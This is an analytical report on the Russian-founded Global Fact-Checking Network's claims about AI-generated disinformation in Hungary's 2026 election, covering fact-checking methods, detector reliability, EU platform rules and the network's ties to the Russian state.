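# The Global Fact-Checking Network's analysis of AI manipulation in Hungary's 2026 election

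## Hungary's April 2026 election and how faked media are checked

On 16 April 2026, four days after Hungary's parliamentary election, the Russian state news agency TASS published *Analysis shows active use of AI-generated content for voter manipulation in Hungary*. The article reported the findings of the Global Fact-Checking Network (GFCN), which TASS had co-founded. The network's analysts wrote that AI-generated content, counterfeit news brands and distorted statistics had been used to manipulate voters, and that the manipulation came "from across the political spectrum". Their account is disputed, partly because of who runs the network and partly because Hungarian and European researchers traced most of the campaign's AI content to the governing party's side and some of the forgeries to Russian operations.

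### The parties and the result

Viktor Orbán had governed Hungary since 2010 at the head of Fidesz, in alliance with the small Christian Democratic People's Party (KDNP). For most of that time he had a two-thirds majority, enough to change the constitution. His challenger, Péter Magyar, was a little-known Fidesz insider and the former husband of a Fidesz minister when he launched a protest movement in the spring of 2024 (Szelényi, 2026, *New Tricks and AI Tools in Hungary's High-Stakes Election*). Magyar's party, Tisza, caught up with Fidesz in the polls within months and led it by ten to twelve points in January 2026.

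Several older opposition parties stood aside to avoid splitting the vote, but the Democratic Coalition put up a national list and candidates in 105 of the 106 constituencies. It campaigned against voting rights for Hungarians living abroad, about 500,000 of whom could vote by post without an address in Hungary. Ellenszél, an online outlet with links to the party, promoted the same cause.

Turnout reached a record 79.56%. Daily News Hungary's *Hungary election 2026* (2026) has the final count of the party-list vote:

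| List | Votes | Share | Seats (of 199) | Seats in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tisza | 3,385,890 | 53.18% | 141 | did not stand |
| Fidesz–KDNP | 2,458,337 | 38.61% | 52 | 135 |
| Mi Hazánk (Our Homeland, far right) | 358,372 | 5.63% | 6 | 6 |

No other list passed the 5% threshold, so the Democratic Coalition lost its place in parliament. Articles from the first days after the vote give Tisza 138 seats, but postal, foreign-mission and transferred votes raised that number, as Reuters reported in *Magyar's parliamentary majority in Hungary increases after final count* (2026).

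Tisza thus won 71% of the seats with slightly more than half the vote. Fidesz had introduced the single-round, strongly majoritarian system after 2010 and had benefited from it three times. Lakmusz's *Before and after the Hungarian elections* (2026) puts Tisza's list vote at 38% of all eligible voters, compared with 37% for Fidesz in 2022, its best result. Szelényi had cited preliminary modelling in which an opposition party might need about 55% of the vote for a bare majority, but Tisza won a two-thirds majority with less.

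### War, Brussels and the end of paid political advertising

Fidesz built its campaign on the war in Ukraine. Fact-checkers at the Hungarian site Lakmusz, whose work underlies EDMO's *The Endgame for Hungary* (2026), saw the party's theme change between elections. It stressed peace in 2022, mainly targeted the "Brussels elite" in 2024, and turned on Ukraine itself in 2026. Fidesz claimed that a Tisza government would obey Brussels, hand Hungarian money to Kyiv and drag the country into the war. At a mass event on 15 March, Orbán used the word "war" twenty times and asked, "We have to choose who will form a government: me or Zelenskyy?"

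That count comes from the election observers of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe. ODIHR's *Statement of Preliminary Findings and Conclusions* (2026) also describes the government repeating the party's message in a national petition and in letters to voters on the prime minister's official letterhead. The observers judged that voters had a genuine choice but that there was "no level playing field". The US government openly supported Orbán. Vice President JD Vance came to Budapest five days before the vote and praised Orbán's energy policy.

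Much of this campaign took place on Facebook, where the rules had just changed. In November 2024, Kroeber-Riel (2024) announced in *An update on political advertising in the European Union* that Google would stop serving political ads in the EU before a new regulation on their transparency and targeting took effect in October 2025. Google complained that the regulation defined political advertising too broadly for it to be identified reliably at scale, and that key technical guidance might arrive only months before the deadline. The restriction began in September 2025. Google's *Update to Political Content policy (September 2025)* (2025) applies it to ads by or for a political actor, unless they are purely private or commercial, and to any ad designed to influence an election.

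Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, stopped delivering political, electoral and social-issue ads on 6 October 2025. In *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025), the company gave similar reasons and added that the limits on targeting would make ads less relevant to the people who saw them. Politicians could still post for free, but the rules no longer allowed them to pay to show a post to people who did not follow them.

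The ban was a large change in Hungary, where ad spending had been far above the European norm. Spending fell afterwards, although Fidesz and its allies repeatedly placed ads in breach of the ban. Fidesz politicians also tried to make up for the lost advertising by posting more. According to Political Capital's *Hungarian Citizen Election Report* (2026), they posted twice as much as either before or their rivals (the wording is ambiguous), yet Tisza's candidates had two to three times their reach.

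The ban also reduced the public record of political advertising. Google closed its report on political ads in the EU in September 2025, and Konrad Bleyer-Simon, a research fellow at the European University Institute, told Desmarais (2026, *'Fabricating proof'*) that the spread of campaign videos had become harder to follow.

### Who did the checking, and who pays them

Most of the Hungarian evidence comes from two organisations, Lakmusz and Political Capital. Lakmusz, whose name means litmus test, is a fact-checking site launched in 2022. Magyar Jeti publishes it, and it works closely with that company's news site 444.hu, as Political Capital's *Fact-checks, disinformation-related research and e-learning materials* explains. Political Capital is a Hungarian research institute that studies disinformation. Two days before the vote, it published *Synthetic Influence* (2026), Demény, Krekó and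 colleagues' study of the campaign's AI videos. Both organisations belong to the Hungarian Digital Media Observatory (HDMO), along with the French news agency AFP and others. HDMO is the Hungarian part of the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), a coordinating body set up in 2020. Thirty-four fact-checking organisations contributed to the April 2026 figures in EDMO's *Orbán's fall sends shockwaves in disinformation's European ecosystem* (2026).

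Two others worked on individual fakes: Lead Stories, an American fact-checking site, and The Cube, the fact-checking team at the pan-European broadcaster Euronews. One of the forgeries impersonated Euronews by using its logo.

The European Commission pays for much of the Hungarian work. It co-finances HDMO through its Digital Europe Programme, and Lakmusz's staff acknowledged in EDMO's *New Hungarian bill could jeopardise funding for local fact checking organisations* that Commission grants have been the site's main source of funding. A hostile article, The European Conservative's *EU Funds Flowing to Hungarian Media Linked to Soros Network*, puts HDMO's budget at €1.3 million for October 2025 to March 2028. Fidesz campaigned against Brussels, so this money was bound to count against its recipients. In February, the Sovereignty Protection Office, a state body created in 2023, alleged that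 two groups "largely financed by the European Commission" were trying to influence the election.

The funding could affect which claims these organisations choose to examine. It matters less when anyone can repeat the check, for instance by playing a recorded speech. Lakmusz also examined Tisza's programme and found that the party had misused price statistics to suggest that some products had become 15 to 24 times more expensive between 2010 and 2025.

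### How to test a suspect video

On 24 March 2026, an account on X posted a video with the Euronews logo in which a woman's voice quoted Magyar as calling Trump "a senile grandpa". Malashenko (2026) checked the video for Lead Stories in *Hungarian Opposition Leader Péter Magyár Did NOT Call Trump 'A Senile Grandpa'*, which describes nearly all the steps fact-checkers routinely follow.

Malashenko traced the footage with a reverse image search, which looks online for other copies of a still from a video. The search led to a rally recording that Magyar had posted on YouTube on 22 March. The footage was real, but the forger had removed the original sound.

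Once a checker has found the source, they can go through the full speech. Magyar was on stage for almost 70 minutes, and the phrase "senile grandpa" did not appear in a machine translation of YouTube's automatic transcript. Checking the full speech also catches genuine quotations that an editor has cut short. Automatic transcripts contain errors and machine translation can lose nuance, so having a Hungarian speaker listen to the recording is a better safeguard than a keyword search.

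Searches of the Euronews site found no such report. An empty search is weak evidence on its own, because newsrooms retitle and delete articles. The publisher's own statement is stronger evidence. Euronews (2026) said that the story was fabricated and that the website that published it had no connection with the broadcaster, even though the article carried a real person's byline.

That website's address had "us" inserted between "euronews" and "com". Malashenko looked it up in Whois, a public lookup service for domain registrations, and found that the domain was four days old, whereas Euronews dates from 1993. The page had already gone offline, but an archived copy imitated the real site's design. A four-day-old domain is not suspicious by itself, but very few honest new sites copy the name and layout of an established broadcaster. The registration date is little help in identifying who was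 responsible, since domain owners can usually hide their names.

Malashenko also ran the soundtrack alone through two AI-detection tools. Hiya gave a 99% likelihood that it was AI-generated, and Hive Moderation gave 91.4%.

### What a detector's percentage means

Detectors of this kind are machine-learning programs trained on genuine and synthetic recordings. They score how closely a new file resembles the synthetic ones, not how much of the file AI produced. In April, a video with Sky News branding claimed that Magyar was leaving the race. *FAKE Sky News Report Falsely Claims Hungarian Opposition Leader Péter Magyar Is...* (Payne, 2026), a second Lead Stories check, reported a Hive score of 99.9% for the video overall, although the pictures were real news footage and only the narration was fake.

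The chance that a detector's 99% score is wrong depends on how often the tool errs and how common fakes are among the files it checks, so readers can't assume it is 1%. Suppose, for illustration, that a detector catches 95% of synthetic clips and wrongly flags 5% of genuine ones. If 20 of 1,000 clips are synthetic, it flags 19 of them and 49 of the 980 genuine clips, so only 19 of its 68 flags, or 28%, are correct. If half the clips were synthetic, 95% of its flags would be correct. Fact-checkers are usually nearer the second case, because they test clips that already look suspicious. Fakes can also get low scores, because compression and re-recording can blur the traces that detectors rely on.

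Above all, the detector's score does not show whether the words are true, since a synthetic voice can read out an accurate news bulletin. In the "senile grandpa" case, the original recording and the broadcaster's denial show, without any detector, that the quotation was invented.

### Falsity, AI use and attribution

Whether an item is false, whether AI helped make it and who made it are separate questions, and the evidence may be stronger for one than for another. For example, Szelényi describes a 600-page tax plan that a pro-government outlet published in September 2025 as Tisza's official programme. Tisza denied it immediately, and Demény and colleagues note that a court later ruled the party's alleged plans for tax rises and pension cuts false. Szelényi is more cautious about whether AI was used, citing "credible indications". Bleyer-Simon, an expert, told Desmarais that Orbán's party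 had forged what appears to be the same document and leaked it to the news site Index, but the article does not give the evidence for this.

Deception often doesn't require AI. In October 2025 the youth wing of Fidesz circulated a clip in which the Tisza politician Romulusz Ruszin-Szendi seemed to say that Hungary should bring back compulsory military service. The audio and video were real, but someone had cut off the start of the sentence, in which he said that the situation did not call for conscription.

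An AI video from the National Resistance Movement (NEM), a campaign group allied to Fidesz, shows European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen phoning Magyar and giving him orders in Hungarian. Orbán also posted it, with a note that it was AI-made. Lakmusz decided not to fact-check such videos because most viewers would recognise them as fiction, though it acknowledged experts' warnings that they can still stir strong emotions. Some videos combine AI-generated scenes with misleadingly cut real footage. Another NEM video, in which Magyar and Ruszin-Szendi drag a young man off to the army, includes the real but truncated clip about military service.

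Attribution is the hardest of the three because the apparent sponsor may not be the real one. In one constituency, Lakmusz found Facebook ads that promoted small opposition parties and disparaged the Tisza candidate. The small parties denied placing the ads and suspected Fidesz. Researchers therefore look for patterns that recur across cases, such as freshly registered news sites, stolen logos and the same accounts spreading one story after another. Malashenko said only that counterfeit newsroom pages and stolen logos are characteristic of at least two Russian-backed campaigns, Storm-1516 and Matryoshka. Euronews reported that researchers had linked the "senile grandpa" article to Storm-1516 specifically, a stronger claim that needs more evidence because anyone can copy a campaign's methods.

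## What the Global Fact-Checking Network reported about the campaign

In March the GFCN accused the EU of tilting social media against Orbán ahead of Hungary's election, and in April it described AI fakes and forged news reports aimed at voters. Searches in English and Russian found neither text on the network's own site, so TASS's articles are the only known source for both. TASS quotes the analysts at length, but its editors may have cut examples or evidence that appeared in the originals.

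### The April analysis

In a 16 April article, TASS quoted the analysts as finding "a wave of political disinformation" that relied on AI, distorted statistics and the spoofing of reputable media brands. Brand spoofing means copying a real news organisation's logo, design or web address to make a fake report look like its work. The analysts said the fakes had targeted "both candidates" and various groups of voters, and they gave three examples.

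The analysts went into most detail on the forged Euronews video, in which Magyar supposedly calls Trump "a senile grandpa" and promises to break off agreements with the United States if he wins. Malashenko noted that these were a nuclear energy agreement of February 2026 and a defence agreement of 2019. Like Malashenko in March, the analysts traced the footage to Magyar's speech of 22 March, noted that the soundtrack had been replaced, and found that the counterfeit site was registered on 20 March. That was two days before the speech, which suggests that the forgers prepared the site first and chose the footage later. Magyar did say "grandpa" about 50 minutes into the speech, but he was talking about social policy.

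This evidence is sound because anyone can check it against the recording and the domain records. But nothing that TASS quotes shows that the forgers used AI in this video, since a person could have read out the quotations. The evidence of AI use comes from Malashenko's detector results.

There is less evidence about the fake Sky News report that Magyar had withdrawn. The analysts said the narration was entirely AI-generated and the pictures were stock news footage, but TASS does not provide a detector score, a source for the footage or a statement from Sky News. The story was easy to disprove because Magyar stayed in the race.

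The remaining example came from the opposition's side, where Ellenszél (spelled "Ellenszel" by TASS) released a series of videos that the analysts described as "aimed at discrediting Hungarians voting from abroad". The message of one clip was that Hungarians abroad would vote for Fidesz just to get money to renovate their local churches, whatever the state of hospitals and schools in Hungary. The analysts pointed to four signs of AI: overly symmetrical faces, plastic-looking expressions, the absence of a natural background and a runtime of exactly 15 seconds. They also complained that the video had no AI label, which in their view directly misled the audience.

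Visual signs like these are weak evidence. Beauty filters and heavy compression can make real faces look smooth and stiff, and newer video generators make fewer such mistakes. The runtime suggests AI because many generators produce clips of a set length, but people who edit for social media also cut videos to round lengths. The analysts were probably still right. According to EDMO, Lakmusz also found an AI video campaign in February and March that repeated the Democratic Coalition's message on postal voting. TASS does not mention that party and calls Ellenszél an opposition outlet, so a foreign reader could easily think the videos were Tisza's.

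### From the examples to the conclusion

The analysts concluded from the incidents that "manipulative efforts originated from across the political spectrum". They called on fact-checkers to examine public officials' statements as rigorously as anonymous disinformation.

There is a good case for this position. A forged news report can mislead a voter whichever party it helps, and an opposition outlet that passes off invented speakers as real Hungarians deserves the same criticism as a governing party that does so. Fact-checkers who concentrate on anonymous fakes can miss more influential falsehoods from ministers. Two of the network's three examples are forgeries that could have hurt Magyar, so it was not simply defending Fidesz.

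But the examples support only part of the conclusion. Ellenszél is the only producer the analysts identify. They don't say who made the two forged news reports, referring only to "the perpetrators", although Euronews had reported in March that researchers linked the forgery bearing its logo to the Russian operation Storm-1516. Caution about attribution is reasonable, but a claim about where manipulation originated requires attribution. TASS's article also includes no AI video from Fidesz or its allies, and no fake that targeted Orbán.

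The analysis lists distorted statistics among the techniques but does not mention them again, though an example would not have been hard to find. Besides the price figures in Tisza's programme, Lakmusz criticised a leading Tisza politician for using misleading data to suggest that emigration was worse from Hungary than from Poland.

The article has no example of a false statement by an official either. One came in February, when Foreign Minister Péter Szijjártó joined two sentences from separate parts of a speech by NATO's secretary-general, Mark Rutte, to make it seem that NATO was about to send troops to Ukraine. Rutte was talking about peacekeepers that some allies had offered to send after a peace agreement.

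In their summary, the analysts wrote of deepfakes and "a high level of technological sophistication". A deepfake shows a real person saying or doing something they did not, and none of the three examples clearly fits. Both forged news reports use narrators, and the Ellenszél clip, as the network describes it, impersonates no particular person. The analysts could have cited a clearer case from October 2025, when Fidesz's campaign director, Balázs Orbán (no relation to the prime minister), posted a realistic AI video in which Magyar seemed to describe pension plans. The claim of sophistication is also questionable, because replacing a soundtrack and registering a lookalike web address take little skill.

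### The March report and the Rapid Response System

Three weeks earlier, the network had been more openly partisan. Its experts said in TASS's *EU digital censorship hands control over Hungarian elections to algorithms*, published on 26 March, that platforms were overlooking rule-breaking by the opposition while subjecting conservatives to "the strictest moderation". They argued that Brussels had "handed algorithms and NGOs the remote control" over the result by activating the Rapid Response System.

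Fact-checkers and civil society groups can use the Rapid Response System to alert platforms to suspicious election content. The system is part of the Code of Conduct on Disinformation, a set of commitments that platforms, fact-checkers and other organisations sign voluntarily. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Disinformation*, which uses the code's earlier name, describes the system's purpose as swift cooperation during elections. The Code of Conduct on Disinformation's *Elections*, on the signatories' website, has a fuller description.

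The system opens automatically four weeks before a national or European election and closes one week after it. A participating organisation that finds a suspicious post, account or trend should first report it through the platform's ordinary reporting tool. It then flags the item through the system and can discuss it with the platform. The platform decides under its own policies what action to take, if any, because signing the code does not commit it to any particular action. The Commission provides logistical support, but neither it nor any other authority can flag content. The participants vary between elections but include the local branch of EDMO, which in Hungary is HDMO.

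The system opened for the Hungarian election on 16 March. The network's experts said the Commission had activated it. The Commission's spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said the system's 44 signatories had made the decision the previous Friday, according to ANSA's *EU activates system to combat online disinformation ahead of Hungarian elections*. Gript, an Irish news site, quotes Regnier calling it "a voluntary system". A decision by the signatories is hard to reconcile with a system that opens automatically, but the Commission did not single out Hungary in either account.

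Anna Andersen, whom the network presents as its expert on geopolitics and cybersecurity, claimed that Brussels uses rapid response mechanisms mainly against right-wing and populist candidates, as in Romania, and rarely against governments loyal to it. If the system opens before every election, its activation is not evidence of such a preference. The participants could still be biased in what they flag. Outsiders cannot easily check this, because only signatories may attend the meetings and, as ODIHR noted, the participants published no interim findings on Hungary before election day.

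### Fear of penalties

Andersen's main argument is that the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, can lead platforms to restrict posts even if no one in Brussels orders a removal. The DSA requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks to elections, and those that break it face heavy fines. A platform unsure what the regulator will accept may therefore act "with a margin of safety", as Andersen put it, and remove more than the law demands. It may also make posts less visible, so that a politician sees views decline and comments disappear but never receives a decision to challenge.

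Signing the code is voluntary, but platforms have an incentive to keep to it because doing so makes it easier to show that they obey the law. In *Code of Conduct on Disinformation signatories publish their latest reports*, the European Commission calls the code a "significant and meaningful benchmark of DSA compliance". *Report by the Digital Services Coordinator in Hungary* (2026), published by Hungary's media authority, NMHH, also lists changes to algorithms and moderation procedures among the ways a platform might meet its duties under the DSA. It adds that only the Commission can enforce the largest platforms' duties on election risks. The Hungarian authority could not order a platform to remove anything. The Commission, which was in open dispute with Orbán's government, was therefore supervising how platforms handled the election in which he was standing.

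None of this shows that platforms removed too much content in Hungary. TASS's article does not identify any post that a platform took down or demoted because of the Rapid Response System. Andersen conceded that there was "no specific moment where the European regulator crossed the line" and instead described a tacit agreement among institutions, which is difficult to prove or disprove. A proper test would compare the reach of similar posts by both parties before and after 16 March, using data that only the platforms hold.

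Andersen also said that many in Brussels would welcome Orbán's political weakening. That was probably true, but Meta and TikTok made the decisions about individual posts, and a motive in Brussels is not evidence of what the companies did.

### EU money and the fact-checkers

The network's experts cited unnamed "civil society critics" who doubted that EU-funded organisations could be impartial about a country that often disputes the Commission's policies. MCC Brussels, a think tank, had made the same complaint, objecting that the Commission itself "significantly funded" many of the code's signatories, according to Brussels Signal's *EC launches DSA crackdown on disinformation ahead of Hungary elections* (2026). Critics quoted in Brussels Signal's *Who is behind DSA’s hunt for so-called ‘disinformation’ on Hungary?* (2026) went further, saying the system let such organisations decide which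 content stayed visible.

MCC Brussels is an offshoot of the Mathias Corvinus Collegium, which has close ties to Orbán, so it was not a neutral observer. It was right about the funding of at least two organisations, HDMO and Lakmusz, which both depend on Commission grants. That is a fair reason to want the participants to publish what they flagged. However, the claim that these organisations decide what stays online is wrong, because a flag is only a request for review.

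### Mass reporting of Orbán's posts

The network also argued that opposition supporters could trigger automatic limits on Orbán's account by reporting his posts en masse. TASS writes that this "can" happen, but its article gives no instance in which it did.

The story had been circulating for about a week. Nilsson-Julien (2026), in *Pro-Orbán actors accuse Meta of interference in Hungarian elections*, traced it to an 18 March post on X by the commentator Mario Nawfal, who said that Facebook was reportedly restricting Orbán's posts after an opposition politician had urged supporters to report them. Mandiner, a Fidesz-aligned newspaper, identified the politician as Dóra Dávid, a Tisza member of the European Parliament and former legal adviser to Meta.

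People closer to the government made similar accusations. Also on 18 March, Philip Pilkington, a visiting fellow at the Mathias Corvinus Collegium, accused a Meta employee of suppressing Orbán's social media. He later attributed the claim to "a senior government source in Budapest". The Sovereignty Protection Office announced an investigation into Facebook on 18 March without consulting the media authority, according to ODIHR.

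In her November 2025 video, Dávid asked her followers to report "lying, false, misleading, and hateful posts" from Fidesz and its circle, and to choose the most suitable category. Nilsson-Julien concluded that this broke no rules, because Meta invites users to report such content. But Dávid did ask people to report one party's posts, so the network's argument was based on a real event.

There is no sign that the appeal affected Orbán's reach. Meta said it had placed no restrictions on the prime minister's accounts and removed none of his posts, and that it had systems for detecting coordinated abuse of its reporting tools. Meta had an interest in denying the accusation, but the accusers offered no evidence against its account. Nawfal did not answer The Cube's questions, and Pilkington could not provide further details.

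### László Toroczkai's accounts

The restrictions on László Toroczkai, the leader of Mi Hazánk, are the most concrete case in the March report, but they have little to do with the Rapid Response System. Meta banned Toroczkai from Facebook and Instagram in May 2019 over anti-Roma remarks that it said violated its policy on hateful conduct. It lifted the ban in December 2024 but reimposed it within days. The signatories first tried out the Rapid Response System during the 2024 European elections, five years after the original ban.

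The case raises a serious problem about the power of a private company. Toroczkai sued in a Hungarian court and partly won, but Meta had not complied with the judgment, according to Magyar Jelen's *András Koltay*, an interview with a Hungarian media-law scholar. The leader of a party that went on to win six seats therefore had no account of his own on the country's most popular platform.

On 11 March, Meta also took down the Facebook page of the Crime Hunters, a vigilante group linked to Mi Hazánk, which had 167,000 followers on the page. The group filmed itself confronting people, often Roma, whom it accused of crimes. Mi Hazánk called the removal foreign interference and censorship. Again, the Rapid Response System cannot have been the cause, because it opened five days later.

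### Advertisements that got past Meta's ban

The network accused platforms of being lenient with the opposition and strict with conservatives. The best-documented rule-breaking on Facebook suggests the reverse, since Meta often failed to stop banned political ads from Fidesz and its allies in time. Most of the evidence comes from Lakmusz, including its last weekly digest before the vote, *A very busy week with political ads worth 2 million forints*.

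| Advertiser | Advertisements | Known spending, reach or removals | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Resistance Movement | All of its AI-generated videos | At least 24 million forints (€62,000) on political ads in the first month of the ban | EDMO |
| Digital Civic Circles, a network of online activists supporting Fidesz | Hundreds of ads recruiting members | No figures | EDMO |
| 14 Fidesz constituency candidates | 181 ads from 1 to 25 January 2026 | Meta took down 19 | ODIHR |
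| "Károly", a new Facebook profile promoting pro-government influencers | More than 30 ads | Over 2 million forints (about €5,200); more than 7 million users | Lakmusz |

The profile picture of "Károly" showed a young Russian businessman. The seven million figure presumably includes many people more than once, since Hungary has only about 8.1 million registered voters.

Meta usually stopped such advertisements only after they had started running, often after hundreds of thousands or even millions of people had seen them. It seemed to react faster after October, but it did nothing about repeat offenders, who could place the same advertisement again. The newsletter Hungarian Observer searched Meta's Ad Library and found at least ten Fidesz-linked pages and organisations that were still promoting political content less than three months before the vote.

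Lakmusz's EU funding might have led it to look harder for offences by Fidesz than by Tisza, but others can search the Ad Library too. Tisza also had less need of paid advertising. The German broadcaster DW reported in October 2025 that Magyar had spent nothing on political ads since entering politics and that his Facebook page had impressive reach without them.

Meta let through 162 of 181 advertisements by governing-party candidates, so it was hardly subjecting conservatives to the strictest moderation. It could still have demoted conservatives' ordinary posts, because ranking those posts is a different process from checking paid advertisements.

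TikTok removed more accounts, including some on each side. In February 2026 it reported taking down two networks of inauthentic accounts. One had 107 accounts in Hungary that amplified criticism of Tisza, and the other had 45 accounts in Ukraine meant to undermine European politicians such as Orbán. The company told ODIHR that in 2025 it had removed two networks in Hungary that favoured Fidesz, one in Hungary that favoured Tisza and one operating from Ukraine. These removals are evidence against the claim that platforms ignored manipulation on the opposition's side. They also support the Global Fact-Checking Network's April conclusion better than its own examples do, although an account that favours a party is not necessarily run by that party.

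Shortly before the vote, Lakmusz identified at least 63 TikTok accounts and 17 Facebook pages, apparently connected, that used AI videos to spread the government's messages. TikTok kept deleting the accounts, but new ones kept appearing. The Facebook pages stayed up almost without interruption.

### The complaint from a separate observer mission

Jerzy Kwaśniewski, president of the Polish legal institute Ordo Iuris, made a more detailed case against the Rapid Response System in a Brussels Signal opinion piece, *Hungary's election was clean. The campaign was not* (2026). The piece presented the conclusions of a mission of nearly a hundred observers, separate from the OSCE's, that he co-led. The mission judged the vote itself honest and technically sound but complained about Facebook, which it said was the main source of political information for some 65% of Hungarian voters.

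Kwaśniewski got two basic facts about the system wrong. Hungary was not the first country where the signatories used it, and the Commission did not appoint 44 "trusted fact-checkers". There were 44 signatories, including platforms, as the GFCN had reported.

The piece makes other claims that would be important if Kwaśniewski had documented them. It says that Facebook notified Orbán, Szijjártó and Fidesz that it had demoted their posts, and that it suppressed posts that mentioned Mi Hazánk by name. The first claim conflicts with Meta's statement that the prime minister's accounts faced no restrictions, unless Meta does not count demotion as a restriction. Kwaśniewski does not quote any of the notices, and even a genuine one might have come from Meta's long-standing fact-checking programme, in which AFP is its partner for Hungary, rather than from the Rapid Response System.

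The mission's analysts also found that Magyar's posts drew more reactions per follower than those of Emmanuel Macron, Narendra Modi or Donald Tusk. Kwaśniewski considered algorithmic amplification the only plausible explanation, but the difference could also arise because a challenger in the last weeks of a high-turnout election has unusually motivated followers, while the leader of a large country has many who rarely react to posts. Within Hungary, Tisza's candidates also had a much larger reach than Fidesz's, and Tisza led in the polls.

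An analysis by MCC Brussels (2026) points to a more mundane factor, the type of account each politician used. Orbán posted mainly from a Facebook Page, while Magyar used a personal profile. Facebook treats Orbán's Page as belonging to a political actor, and it has less reach as a result. This rule could have put Orbán at a real disadvantage without anyone at Meta or in Brussels choosing a side. Meta's internal data could show how large the effect was, but Facebook did not respond when ODIHR's observers asked for a meeting.

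## Who runs the network and how it measures up as a fact-checker

The Global Fact-Checking Network dates from 20 November 2024, when TASS and ANO Dialog Regions signed a memorandum at a Moscow forum called "Dialogue on Fakes 2.0". ANO Dialog Regions and its parent, ANO Dialog, are Russian non-profit organisations with close links to the Kremlin. World Youth Festival's *Dialogue on Fakes 2.0 Forum Presented Concept of International Fact-Checking Association* (2024) reports that Vladimir Tabak, who directs both organisations, presented the plan for the network at the forum. The other speakers included the head of TASS, a former Austrian foreign minister and the creator of Rybar, a Russian military Telegram channel.

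The organisers published a code of conduct on the same day. The following February, the Russian Embassy in Nepal posted *On the Code of Responsible Fact-Checking*, which invited would-be members to email an address at Dialog Regions about their experience of countering fakes. The website opened on 8 April 2025, and Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Maria Zakharova announced it at a briefing the next day. She called the network a "global civic initiative" but also said her ministry had supported the forum where it began, as reported in TASS's *Russia-led fact-checking association launches platform to fight fake news*.

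### The founders and the Russian state

On 27 February 2022, three days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the board of the European Alliance of News Agencies (EANA) unanimously suspended TASS, which lost access to the alliance's resources, according to FENA's *The European Alliance of News Agencies (EANA) suspends TASS from Alliance*. The reason EANA gave was that new Russian media rules had left TASS unable to provide unbiased news, not that TASS had published a particular false report. Russia's regulator had ordered independent media not to call the war an invasion, according to The Moscow Times' *European News Agencies Alliance Suspends Russia's TASS* (2022). The alliance's general assembly confirmed the suspension that May.

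The EU sanctioned ANO Dialog on 28 July 2023. According to the grounds in the Council of the European Union's *Council Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/1563* (2023), Moscow's city IT department created the organisation in 2019, and it has close links to the presidential administration. The Council held that ANO Dialog had spread propaganda about the annexed Ukrainian territories and instructed Readovka, a Telegram channel that published disinformation about the war. The Council also linked it to War on Fakes, a self-described fact-checking project that spread false claims about the invasion.

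The same regulation sanctions Timofey Vasiliev, an ANO Dialog department head who ran War on Fakes and also uses the name "Timofey Vi". TASS named "Timofei Vi" as one of the network's experts when the website opened.

In September 2024 the United States sanctioned ANO Dialog, Dialog Regions and Tabak, who had previously held several posts in Russia's presidential administration. The US Treasury's *Treasury Takes Action as Part of a U.S. Government Response* accuses ANO Dialog of links to Doppelgänger, a Russian operation known for faking the websites of real news organisations, the technique the network condemned in its Hungarian analysis. The Treasury also alleges that Tabak and Dialog Regions officials coordinated with the Russian government on bot accounts that would mislead Americans about where to vote. OFAC's *Sanctions List Search* still listed ANO Dialog in September 2026.

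Sanctions are government decisions, not court verdicts, and neither the Council nor the Treasury published the underlying evidence with its announcement. The Treasury's text also gets the chronology wrong, attributing the EU sanctions of July 2023 to deepfake plans that it dates to late autumn of that year. The evidence for Tabak's role in the network does not depend on these allegations. The organisers of a June 2025 forum in Nizhny Novgorod named him as the network's president in Global Digital Forum's *GFCN Announces the Launch of Free Educational Projects for Fact-Checkers Worldwide*.

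Anastasovska's *Imitation or disinformation* describes a third founder, the New Media School, as a media training centre. The school appears to be the body that Russian organisers call the New Media Workshop in English. At the June forum, the workshop's head, Mikhail Kanavtsev, said the network needed people who accept a "multipolar world", and tools for "our media practice and political activity". Fact-checkers elsewhere usually try to keep political activity out of their work.

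### Members, audience and money

Zakharova said in April 2025 that the network had more than 30 foreign journalists and investigators as members or collaborators. In June, Tabak counted over 55 experts from 37 countries. The latest available figure, from an investigation by Rosauro for the Brazilian fact-checking agency Lupa, is 73 members in the second half of 2025.

The network admits both organisations and individuals, and the individuals need not be journalists. One member, Roigar López Rivas, was a deputy minister in the Venezuelan government. Another, the Australia-based writer Tim Anderson, has called the 2022 massacre of civilians in Bucha a fraud. Lapsha Media, a member that presents itself as a fact-checking agency, is a project of ANO Dialog, one of the network's founders.

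The Brazilian journalist Lucas Leiroz wrote a training module on fact-checking in wartime, in which he argues that people who don't know about events in Ukraine since 2014 could see Russia's invasion as unprovoked. He belongs to the BRICS Journalists Association, which the EU sanctioned in July 2025. According to EEAS's *Russian hybrid threats*, Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary group, created the association.

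The size of the network's audience is uncertain. An adviser to Tabak said in June 2025 that its 22 investigations had drawn more than 2.5 million views. EUvsDisinfo, a project of the EU's diplomatic service, found that the network's YouTube channel had four subscribers and no video with more than 14 views, and that its X account had 92 followers, according to an article republished by Res Publica as *Fake fact-checking* (2025). Both counts may be right, since the first concerns articles and may include copies on other sites. But with so few followers of its own, the network probably depends on TASS and other partners to reach readers.

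The network's budget is not publicly known. Media Bias/Fact Check's *Global Fact Checking Network* reports that the network's website does not disclose its ownership or funding. Members pay an annual fee, but Rosauro could not find the amount in the statute or the membership procedure, or any information on whether the network pays its contributors. Given its founders, the network very likely receives state funding, but how much and through what channels is unknown.

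### The case for an alternative

The network's supporters argue that a few Western organisations have too much power to decide what counts as true. Zakharova accused the West of "biased pseudo-fact-checking". Leiroz wrote of a "narrative monopoly" and recommended countering it with scepticism and a plurality of views. At the founding forum, the former Austrian foreign minister Karin Kneissl recalled that the 2003 invasion of Iraq had rested on a lie. Her example is strong because Western governments made false claims about Iraqi weapons and many respected newspapers repeated them.

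Tabak also said that there were only two fact-checking organisations in the world, apparently meaning the International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN) and the European Fact-Checking Standards Network (EFCSN), and that they did not reach more than 120 countries. The IFCN, run by the American journalism institute Poynter, had 182 verified organisations in 57 countries in mid-2025, according to Poynter's *As threats grow, fact-checkers double down on standards, IFCN report finds*. That leaves 136 of the UN's 193 member states without a verified organisation, so Tabak's number of countries is plausible. But he was wrong that there are only two organisations, since the Arab Fact-Checkers Network (AFCN), led by an Arab journalists' organisation, brings together fact-checkers from across the Arab region.

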